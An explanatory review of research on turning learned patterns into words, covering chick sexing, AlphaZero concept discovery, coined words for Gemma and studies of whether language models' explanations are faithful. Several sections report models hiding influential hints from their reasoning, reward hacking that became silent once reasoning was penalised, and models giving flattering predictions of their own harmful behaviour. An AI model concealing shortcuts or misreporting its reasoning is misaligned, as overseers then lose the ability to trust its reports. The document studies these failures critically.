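Biederman and Shiffrar tried to put part of the skill into words. They asked Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years, to circle the important area in 18 pictures. When they compared the circled areas, they noticed that the bump was convex in males and flat or concave in females. Carlson agreed that this was the difference.

The researchers then asked students and staff at two universities, none with any experience, to sort the 18 pictures by sex. Participants at one university next spent about a minute reading instructions on where to find the bump and what shape to look for (round in males, pointed or flat in females). Both groups then sorted the same pictures again in a different order.

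| Group | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners who read the instructions | 60.5% | 84% |
| Beginners who did not | 59.0% | 54.1% |
| Professionals | 72% | – |

The instructed beginners also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the 18 pictures, the correlation between the two groups' accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.82. This suggests the beginners had learned something close to what the professionals use.

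But the beginners hadn't become better sexers than the professionals. The researchers had deliberately included rare and difficult types in the pictures, and the professionals were used to live birds, whose bumps they can press to see the shape better. The researchers had also found their rule in the same 18 pictures they used for the test, so 84% may overstate how well the rule works on new pictures.

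The rule also leaves out part of the skill. The sexers spent years learning rare "types". One sexer counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were more than 1,000. Biederman and Shiffrar suspect that experts recognise these types individually, because the simple difference in shape isn't visible in them.

The instruction showed beginners both where to look and what to look for. Carlson's circles showed only where to look, as a heat map does, so somebody still had to notice the shape.

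Sometimes nobody finds such a rule, and people have to learn the pattern entirely from examples. *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms* reports that untrained people can learn to detect the "gist" of an abnormal breast X-ray from feedback alone. Only some participants learned it, though, so whether a pattern can be learned may depend on the learner.

### Knowledge that only the machine has

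AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. It plays better than any person, but nobody can ask it to point out what matters in a position. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find ideas in AlphaZero that grandmasters lacked and teach those ideas to them.

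They write $H$ for people's concepts and knowledge and $M$ for the machine's. *Machine-only knowledge*, $M-H$, is whatever the machine represents and people do not. Their best-known example is move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 in the board game Go. The move surprised both Lee and the commentators.

Schut and colleagues count new ways of reasoning with familiar ideas as machine-only knowledge, but not a program's ability to win by calculating further ahead. Much of what AlphaZero represents is familiar to human players. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal representation.

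### Finding a concept vector

Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can pass to another to help with a task. They assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in AlphaZero's internal representation, and they call this direction a *concept vector*.

AlphaZero combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out many possible continuations. The search produces a best line of play and various worse ones. If some property of the position is stronger throughout the best line than in the worse ones, increasing it may be the purpose of the plan behind the best line.

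Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal representation at step $t$ of the best line, and let $z_{t,j}^-$ be its representation at the same step of a worse line that branches off at step $j$. The concept vector $v$ solves

$$\min_v \lVert v\rVert_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^{+}\;\ge\; v^\top z_{t,j}^{-}\quad\text{for all } t\le T,\; j\le \tilde T$$

Here $T$ is the length of the best line and $\tilde T$ is the latest branching point. The weighted sum $v^\top z$ measures how strongly the concept is present. The term $\lVert v\rVert_1$ is the total size of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on only a few of the network's numbers.

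Suppose the representation had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the best line and (2, 3, 4) on a worse one. The vector (0, 1, 0) would work because it gives 5 for the best line and 3 for the worse one. A vector of zeros would also satisfy the inequality as written, so a practical version has to require a minimum gap. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the researchers reverse the inequality.

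This method solves a separate problem for each candidate concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder splits up the whole representation at once. The researchers then look for other positions in which the same vector satisfies the inequalities. These positions, called the concept's *prototypes*, serve as its teaching examples.

### Two filters

Many of the vectors were useless because they captured something people already knew or applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore kept only concepts that were new and teachable.

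The researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved partway through training. They picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the concept's prototypes. They trained this student on some of the prototypes and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it improved much less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

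To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network. They worked out the independent directions in which each set of representations varied. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 directions and the human games in 7,857. If $u_i^h$ are the human directions and $u_i^a$ are AlphaZero's, the novelty score of $v$ is

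$$\min_{\beta}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i u_i^{h}\Big\rVert^2-\min_{\gamma}\Big\lVert v-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i u_i^{a}\Big\rVert^2$$

The score is positive if $k$ of AlphaZero's directions can reproduce the concept more accurately than $k$ human ones. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every $k$ they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

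The novelty score compares AlphaZero's games with human games. A grandmaster may know an idea that rarely comes up in human play, and that idea would still score as new. A high score is evidence that a concept is more typical of AlphaZero's play than of human play, but it does not show that people lack the concept.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the surviving concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts, different from the others' and with no labels, in three phases:

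1. The grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles for each concept.
2. The grandmaster saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's preferred lines of play.
3. The grandmaster tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
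| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The published improvement for the fourth grandmaster is 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 of 16 (44%) but not the 7 of 15 listed in the same table.

In one of the puzzles, White has to develop a bishop. The grandmaster put it on a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, provoking Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This seemingly wasted move drew the pawn forward, leaving a weakness beside Black's king. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, which players value at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. The sacrifice leaves White better off because of that weakness, and would lose if the pawn had not moved.

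Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but combining the two is new. The grandmaster described the idea as "useful" but "not natural", and went from solving none of four puzzles on it to solving two of four.

### What the scores support

All four grandmasters improved, but together they solved only 11 more puzzles. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but that error looks too small. The grandmasters did better on eight concepts, the same on three and worse on two. Any whole-number changes that fit this pattern and add up to 11 give a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain would still be statistically significant if the error is near that minimum, but a cruder test that counts only how many concepts improved or worsened gives p = 0.11.

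A real gain might also come from something other than the concepts. After seeing a dozen surprising solutions, a grandmaster may simply start looking for surprising moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already search for such moves. The possibility is still worth taking seriously because, in their own experiment, student networks trained on a concept's prototypes also got better at random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students therefore learned something more general than the concept.

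A control group could have separated these effects by studying AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as some of the student networks did. With only four grandmasters, all world champions, Schut and colleagues could hardly have formed groups large enough to compare. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) used controls when teaching two basic chess tactics: the fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once, and the pin, in which a piece can't move without exposing a more valuable one. Some learners saw the best moves with no explanation, some with a placebo explanation and some with one they could act on.

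The study counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable because AlphaZero is much stronger than any person, but it means the study measured agreement with AlphaZero, not whether the grandmasters would win more games. A player might also find the first move without seeing the plan behind it.

The study also can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because the grandmasters saw only concepts that had passed the teachability filter. The other 97.6% may not have been too hard for people to learn. Schut and colleagues attribute that figure to their requirement that the student rarely agree with the finished program. Many of the rejected vectors may therefore have been ideas that earlier versions had already learned. The filter also tested whether a neural network could learn a concept, which may be a poor guide to whether a person could.

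Nobody turned what the grandmasters learned into a stated reason. Schut and colleagues describe the concept behind the bishop puzzle as using tactics against an opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive ends, a description that would fit many chess plans. They concede that it may not be clear what this puzzle and another from the same concept have in common.

A more direct test would check whether a person can recognise the concept itself. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes teaching people something like "superhuman chess concept 23" through examples and quizzes, then measuring how accurately they predict whether new positions contain it. A grandmaster who had only learned to look for surprising moves would do badly on this test if the positions without the concept also called for surprising moves.

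Professional Go provides evidence on a larger scale because players have trained with strong programs for years. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, measured how strongly the unsettled parts of a board depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" peaked in 2016–2019, after AlphaGo's victory, and has stayed high since, close to the level of a strong Go program. Players may have learned a way of playing that nobody explained to them.

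But the rise began after 2008, when Go programs were still far weaker than top professionals. Cerioli and colleagues link it to early programs such as Crazy Stone, but their data show only that the rise and these programs came at about the same time. The title's claim that AI taught people is therefore plausible for the years after 2016 but doubtful before then.

### Coining words for machine concepts

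Schut and colleagues used puzzles to avoid the problem of language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) address it in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They argue that people and machines have different concepts, so people should coin new words, or *neologisms*, for the machines' concepts.

A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table, and "thing" applies to almost everything. People can also combine words, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Hewitt and colleagues add that a new word helps prevent false familiarity. Researchers found a unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". An invented name would have reminded people that the unit might differ from what they mean by sentiment.

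Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in ordinary words may be possible for any concept, but argue that it would be too cumbersome to use in conversation. This is a good argument for new words, but it weakens the claim in their title that the existing vocabulary is inadequate, because if a long description is always possible, that vocabulary is only inconvenient.

Their method for teaching a language model a new word changes very little of the model. A language model starts by replacing each word or part of a word with a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The researchers add a word $w$ with a new embedding $E_w$ and leave all the model's other numbers alone. They then collect prompts $x$ that contain the new word, each with a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, and solve

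$$\min_{E_w}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L(x,y_c,y_r)\big]$$

The loss $L$ falls as the model becomes more likely to give the preferred answer and less likely to give the rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones. Because nothing else changes, the model behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

Two of their experiments taught a human concept to Gemma, a small model from Google. In one, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, and it nearly always guessed 5 or 7. Even with 100 guesses, it had only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number. Teaching it a new word for varied answers raised this chance substantially.

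A third experiment tried instead to learn something from Gemma. The researchers had it answer each question several times and score its own answers. They then trained a new word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers, so that the word stood for what Gemma rates as good. When they used the word to ask for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, Gemma's answer was effusive. When they asked for an "extremely not good" one, Gemma refused to give a recipe, although they had never trained the word with "not".

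So people can learn from the word that Gemma tends to score refusals low. But the effect was modest (average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5), and the researchers could have learned much the same by reading the best and worst answers.

### Asking a model what its new word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a later version of Gemma on new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and incorrect answers. They then asked the model to define the words, although the training examples had never described what they meant.

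To check a definition, the researchers put it into the prompt in place of the new word and measured whether the model's answers changed in the same way. They call this *plug-in evaluation*. A score of 0% means the model behaved as it normally does, and 100% means it behaved as in the training examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
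| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Incorrect answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | −1% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The long descriptions worked nearly as well as the words themselves, but Gemma did not write them alone. It answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model condensed the answers into one description. The stronger model may have noticed how Gemma was writing as well as what it said about the word. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like", which Gemma may have used more often in its answers without describing the habit. If so, even the 32% may overstate how well Gemma could explain the new word.

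A high score doesn't guarantee an accurate definition. The description for incorrect answers was an instruction to reply with random words or characters, misspell things and sometimes refuse. Such replies are incorrect, which may be why they scored above 100%, but the description covers much more than being incorrect.

In an early experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of the word for single-sentence answers, and its list included "lack". They thought this was a mistake, but tried asking for "a lack answer". The average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and a recipe for tiramisu shrank to a few words, including "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." A larger Google model, Gemini, also gave much shorter answers to the same request.

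Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they have the right effect on a model but people see them as unrelated to the concept. A summary of the work, *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, points out that "lack" even captured the terse tone better than "single-sentence" did. It also acknowledges that nobody has worked out when models can describe a learned concept.

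### A concept or only a label

"Lack" passes plug-in evaluation, but a person would learn almost nothing about the answers from it. The test measures whether a definition works on a model, so it can't show whether people have learned the concept. Hewitt and colleagues note in their original proposal that being able to refer to a concept doesn't mean understanding it.

People could already name the seven concepts in the table, so the experiments show that the method can recover a known meaning but not whether it can reveal an unknown one. Another word in the follow-up came closer to a machine concept. It stood for answers that a stronger model, Gemini, assigns a higher probability. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it was given five examples in the prompt. People can use the word to get these answers without learning what the answers have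 in common.

A word conveys a concept when people can apply it to new cases much as the model does. The word alone is rarely enough. Someone who read ten "lack" answers would quickly see that they are terse, and "lack" would then be a convenient name for the style. The examples would teach the concept, and the word would make it easier to discuss. Similarly, "superhuman chess concept 23" could become a useful name for grandmasters who had learned to recognise the concept, but for everyone else it would only be a label.

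Even then, people and models may disagree about where a word applies. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) gave five models that handle both images and text new names for made-up objects, then showed them increasingly altered versions. A comparison with 2,400 human judgments found that the models extended the names to objects that people rejected. People who learn a machine's concept from examples could also misjudge where it stops applying, and typical examples wouldn't reveal the mistake.

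## Asking a language model what it relied on

Unlike AlphaZero or the retina network, a language model can answer in words when someone asks it to explain a decision. This seems the easiest way to put a learned pattern into words, provided the answer describes what produced the decision. The answer may instead be a *rationalisation*, an explanation that makes a decision look reasonable without describing what produced it. People who rationalise aren't necessarily lying, because they may believe their own explanation.

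### People who cite the wrong causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position. When the interviewers suggested that position had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

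In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Memorising such pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Both statements may well have been true, but neither explains why memorising the pairs made the answer more common.

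Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, who asked people to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to hold at once. When someone got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging as a hint. The person typically thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which was a useless hint. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and the swinging cord hadn't.

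Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people explain their decisions by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual causes. Their explanations are therefore right when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, and wrong otherwise. Research on bystanders supports this. People are less likely to help a person in distress when others are present, but participants in the experiments denied that the others had affected them. People who only heard the experiments described also expected no effect.

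These experiments can't show how often everyday explanations are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations where they expected people to be mistaken. But learned patterns are often neither noticeable nor plausible, so they are the kind of cause people would miss in themselves. A language model might do better than people if it had some access to its own calculations.

### Two ways to add 36 and 59

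In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compared a model's explanation with the calculation it performed. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model made by their employer, Anthropic. They built a replacement model that approximates part of Claude's calculations with 30 million features, few of them active at once, and traced which features influenced which others.

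Claude adds 36 and 59 along two paths at the same time. One path estimates that the sum is roughly 92. The other computes only the last digit, which is 5 because 6 plus 9 is 15. The number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92 is 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced the sum again in this longer conversation and found the same features behind the answer. Lindsey and colleagues point out that Claude learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its weights until its sums were right, and it learned to explain by imitating training text in which people explained their own method.

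Claude also uses the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" when nobody has asked it to add. For example, the feature was active when Claude predicted the publication year of volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960, which is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. This is good evidence that the feature affects Claude itself and not just the replacement model.

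Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three other models represent numbers as a kind of helix. They propose that the models add by manipulating this helix, a method that schools also don't teach. A helix rises as it turns, so it can encode both a number's rough size and its place in a repeating cycle, such as the last digit.

Claude's explanation is a rationalisation, but it is also a correct proof that the sum is 95. Anyone can check it, so it is a good stated reason for the answer even though it isn't a faithful explanation. The difference matters more in medicine, where a model might recommend a test and cite the patient's thirst and high glucose. A doctor can confirm both facts, but they aren't enough to decide whether the test is needed, and the recommendation may have depended on the hour the patient arrived.

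Lindsey and colleagues also traced some medical answers. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and pain in the upper right of her abdomen, and asked Claude which other symptom to ask about. Claude suggested asking about visual disturbances and explained that the case pointed to preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Features for preeclampsia were active although the researchers hadn't mentioned it. When they suppressed these features, Claude's most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of a gallbladder problem. So the condition Claude named did influence its answer.

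In another case, about a man with breathlessness and swollen ankles, Claude suggested asking about chest pain. It explained at length that chest pain could point to a blocked heart artery and change the treatment. But Claude's features for a blocked artery received only weak input from the symptoms in the question, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it had weighed that diagnosis against heart failure.

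These cases show that a model's explanations can be faithful or unfaithful, but not how often each happens. The tracing method gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can estimate how often a model's explanations are faithful by adding a known influence to the prompt. They mostly do this with reasoning models, which write out steps before the final answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

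Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation isn't necessarily more faithful.

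Young used the same six types of hint on 12 models whose weights are public, again including DeepSeek-R1. The hints changed 10,276 answers. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its changed answers, the lowest rate, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did.

Small differences between models mean little, because the results depend on the method used to judge the reasoning. Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, and their overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The 50-point gap between the best and worst models is much too large to be explained by the choice of method.

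An average also hides differences between hints. Across the 12 models, the rate was 53.9% for hints in which somebody suggests an answer. Young cites an even larger difference from a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model may therefore fail to credit advice it follows, even if it openly rejects bad advice.

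Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suggests that models recognise a hint's influence and systematically suppress mention of it in their answers. That goes further than the evidence, because a final answer normally leaves out most of the reasoning. But whatever the explanation, someone who reads only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

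*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) challenges the whole approach, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, a hint might lead a model to look again at option C and find a good argument that then determines its answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete but not false. A model may also mention a hint that had no effect on its answer.

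This is a fair objection to calling every omission a rationalisation, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what a decision depended on. If the model would have chosen B without the professor's remark, that person needs to know about the remark, however good the argument for C is.

Hint tests probably also make self-reports look more reliable than they would be for learned patterns. A planted hint is a sentence in the question that the model can just repeat. If a model mentions only 25% of such hints, there is little reason to expect it to mention a combination of eighty weak cues, or a feature it has no word for.

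### Penalising open talk of shortcuts

Training can make written reasoning less informative. Developers often train models by rewarding high-scoring answers, and models sometimes find shortcuts that earn the reward without doing the task properly, which is called reward hacking. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, training led a model to exploit hints for reward more often, but the model mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

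Penalising a model for discussing shortcuts can make it mention them less without making it take fewer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that put this kind of pressure on the written reasoning. According to the results quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, but signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

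If the 26% fairly measures how many more shortcuts the model took, the number of silent ones roughly quadrupled. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would have been 126 by the end, about 46 of them silent.

In a comparable run where the written reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the fall in mentions in the other run, though a comparison of two runs can't show how large the effect would usually be. A developer who read only the reasoning from that other run would have thought the model was improving.

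In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI reported that models increasingly solve problems without visible reasoning, which leaves people less text to examine.

### Facts assembled from scattered data

Models can sometimes put into words a pattern that their training data never stated. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and a place they called "City 50337". No example named the place, and every known city was at least 2,000 km away from it, so the model couldn't guess from a close neighbour. The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the distances, and it answered Paris.

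The experiment used five cities and ten trained versions of the model. On average, the models named the right city 56% of the time. They could also use the city's identity to answer other questions, such as ones about the local food.

In a second task, the researchers trained models on the inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names, one pair of numbers at a time. The models could then write definitions of most of the simple functions, such as $x+14$, but struggled with more complicated ones.

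A third task required models to combine evidence, much as in the ketoacidosis example. The researchers trained each model on single tosses of a coin that landed heads either 70% or 80% of the time. A head multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% coin by only 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, and telling the coins apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models often chose the wrong number when the researchers asked for the probability of heads. But models trained on the 80% coin gave "0.8" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did, and the researchers used this difference to correctly identify the coin for 22 of 24 versions of GPT-3.5 and all 8 versions of GPT-4.

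Treutlein and colleagues could check all these answers because they had chosen the cities, functions and coins themselves. A model might often answer "$x+14$" whatever its training, so to rule out lucky guesses they also measured how often it gave the same definition when they asked about the other functions. A model that picked at random from the 19 definitions would be right about 5% of the time, and the trained models did better than this kind of baseline.

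This is progress from a learned pattern to a stated fact, but Paris already had a name, and the label "City 50337" showed the model that there was something to identify. When the researchers mixed two functions together without any label, models identified the pair more often than chance but did poorly. The experiments tested what models had learned, but not whether they could say which part of it had produced a particular decision.

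### Describing a trained tendency

Other researchers have asked models about their own behaviour. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to make risky choices, then asked how it would describe its approach to choosing between two lotteries. The model answered "Risk-seeking". *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) stresses that nobody had trained the models in these experiments to describe themselves. Betley and colleagues could check the model's answer because they knew which tendency they had trained.

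A correct description doesn't prove that the model examined itself. In follow-up work by Wang and colleagues, a model could still report its preference for risk when the only change was an added steering vector. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* takes this as a sign of introspection. A simpler possibility is that the vector makes everything to do with risk more prominent, including risky choices and the word "risk-seeking", much as a similar vector makes a model name owls in subliminal learning. The vector would then cause both the behaviour and the accurate description, without the model having observed its own behaviour.

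*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* found that a single steering vector was enough to reproduce the effect, but that the representations were specific to one domain. A model's success in describing one tendency is therefore little evidence that it can describe another.

Plunkett and colleagues ran a harder test, which *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also summarises. They trained two OpenAI models to make decisions by weighing several attributes, using randomly generated weights. A model might learn to count price twice as heavily as size when choosing a flat. The models could then report these weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training made their reports more accurate.

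This is stronger evidence than the lottery experiment because the weights were random, so a model couldn't work them out from general knowledge of how people or AI systems choose. The models also reported numbers, which the researchers could compare directly with the weights they had set. But each weight belonged to an attribute with an ordinary name, so the experiment doesn't show whether this kind of training would help models describe a feature that has no name.

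A model's description of itself can also change when its behaviour changes. Training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as wrong answers to trivia questions, can make a model harmful in general. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on data known to cause this change and then on data known to reverse it. The models rated themselves as significantly more harmful after the first stage than before it or after the second.

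Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that such ratings are informative about a model's safety. They probably are when the change is as large as this one. To show that the ratings reflect the model itself, researchers would also have to ask it to rate other AI systems, because harmful training might lower its ratings of all AI systems.

### Self-knowledge or general knowledge

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, made this kind of comparison on a large scale. They measured the behaviour of 12 models, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, on nine sets of tests. One set measured, for each school or university subject, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. They asked each model to predict its own rates and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the measured rates, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 would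 mean none.

The researchers then asked the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If a model has special knowledge of itself, its predictions about itself should match its behaviour more closely than its predictions about agents in general.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its answers about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
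| Its answers about AI in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answers about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answers about AI in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Models' answers about themselves were no better than their answers about AI in general. When asked about themselves, models gave more flattering answers, predicting rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower. Larger and newer models were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour.

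This closely resembles Nisbett and Wilson's finding about bystanders, since in both cases an outsider's account is about as good as an insider's. But a poor result means little on tests where all models behave alike, because there is almost nothing distinctive for a model to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of the measurable variation was specific to each model. The share ranged from about 4% on tests of which subjects a model finds difficult to about 97% on tests of whether it follows company policy when acting as an agent. Models' answers about themselves were poor even on the policy tests.

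These results are consistent with the more successful experiments. Betley and colleagues trained one strong tendency into a model and asked about it in general terms. Blandfort and Pawar asked about many tendencies that came from ordinary training, and their correlations measure whether a model can predict where it will behave worse, not whether it knows its overall tendency. A model could know that it is risk-seeking and still be unable to predict which risks it will take. To explain a single decision, it would need this more detailed knowledge.

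Blandfort and Pawar also trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. This could improve the models' predictions of the kinds of behaviour in the records, but the gains didn't transfer broadly to other kinds. The training also changed how the models behaved, so their predictions partly reflected their behaviour before training.

### Checking a self-report

Suppose a language model reads a patient's hospital record, puts the chance of ketoacidosis at 85%, and explains that the patient refilled a prescription late. The hospital can test this explanation by changing only the refill date and running the model again. If the late refill was the main reason, the estimate should fall a lot. If it falls only to 84%, the late refill was one of many weak cues, and the explanation was misleading even though the model did use the refill.

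The hospital should also change details that the explanation left out, such as the hour of arrival. Researchers do this in hint tests with a cue they have planted, and they find that models often omit influences that matter. In a real record, nobody knows in advance which omissions to look for, so the hospital can check a self-report only for influences that somebody has thought of.

A second model can then read the same record and explain why an AI system might have given this estimate. If its explanation predicts the effects of the changes as well as the first model's explanation does, the first explanation may still be correct, but it is no evidence that the first model has access to its own calculations. The hospital could have got the same information from the second model, and it has no reason to trust the first model on questions where an outsider would be wrong.

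A single accurate report may only be a plausible guess, so the hospital needs a record of how often the model's reports are accurate. That record should cover new patients and the same kind of decision, since ability in one domain may not carry over to another. The hospital should measure accuracy again whenever developers retrain the model, especially if the training rewarded or penalised what the model wrote in its reasoning.

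If a model relies on a feature that has no name, nobody knows what to change, and the model's explanation may be vague or use the nearest familiar word. Researchers can still treat the explanation as a hypothesis and test whether the word applies to the right cases, as they did when they asked Gemma to define newly coined words.

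## Whether some patterns are beyond human comprehension

When researchers fail to put a pattern into words, the failure alone doesn't show whether a good description exists. According to one argument, some patterns have none:

1. People can hold only so much in mind.
2. Some true regularities lose accuracy if anyone shortens them to that size.
3. A faithful explanation must keep the accuracy.
4. Therefore, some patterns have no explanation that a person could follow.

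The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject or weaken a premise.

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a mathematical version of this question. It defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model, and measures the explanation's length by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the number of bits in the shortest computer program that computes the function. An explanation counts as interpretable by people if its length is below some limit $k$.

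### More rules than descriptions

Suppose a model predicts an illness from twenty yes-or-no cues. The cues can occur in $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, combinations. A rule assigns yes or no to each combination, so there are $2^{1,048,576}$ possible rules.

Short descriptions are much scarcer. There are two descriptions of one bit, four of two bits and so on, which makes at most $2^{k+1}-1$ descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer. With a limit of 1,000 bits, that is just under $2^{1001}$. Each description can single out only one rule, so the share of rules that have one is at most

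$$\frac{2^{1001}}{2^{1,048,576}}=2^{-1,047,575}$$

A thousand bits is only about a sentence of ordinary computer text, but a longer limit or some tolerance for error makes little difference.

| Longest description allowed | Errors allowed | Share of rules covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits (a sentence) | None | At most $2^{-1,047,575}$ |
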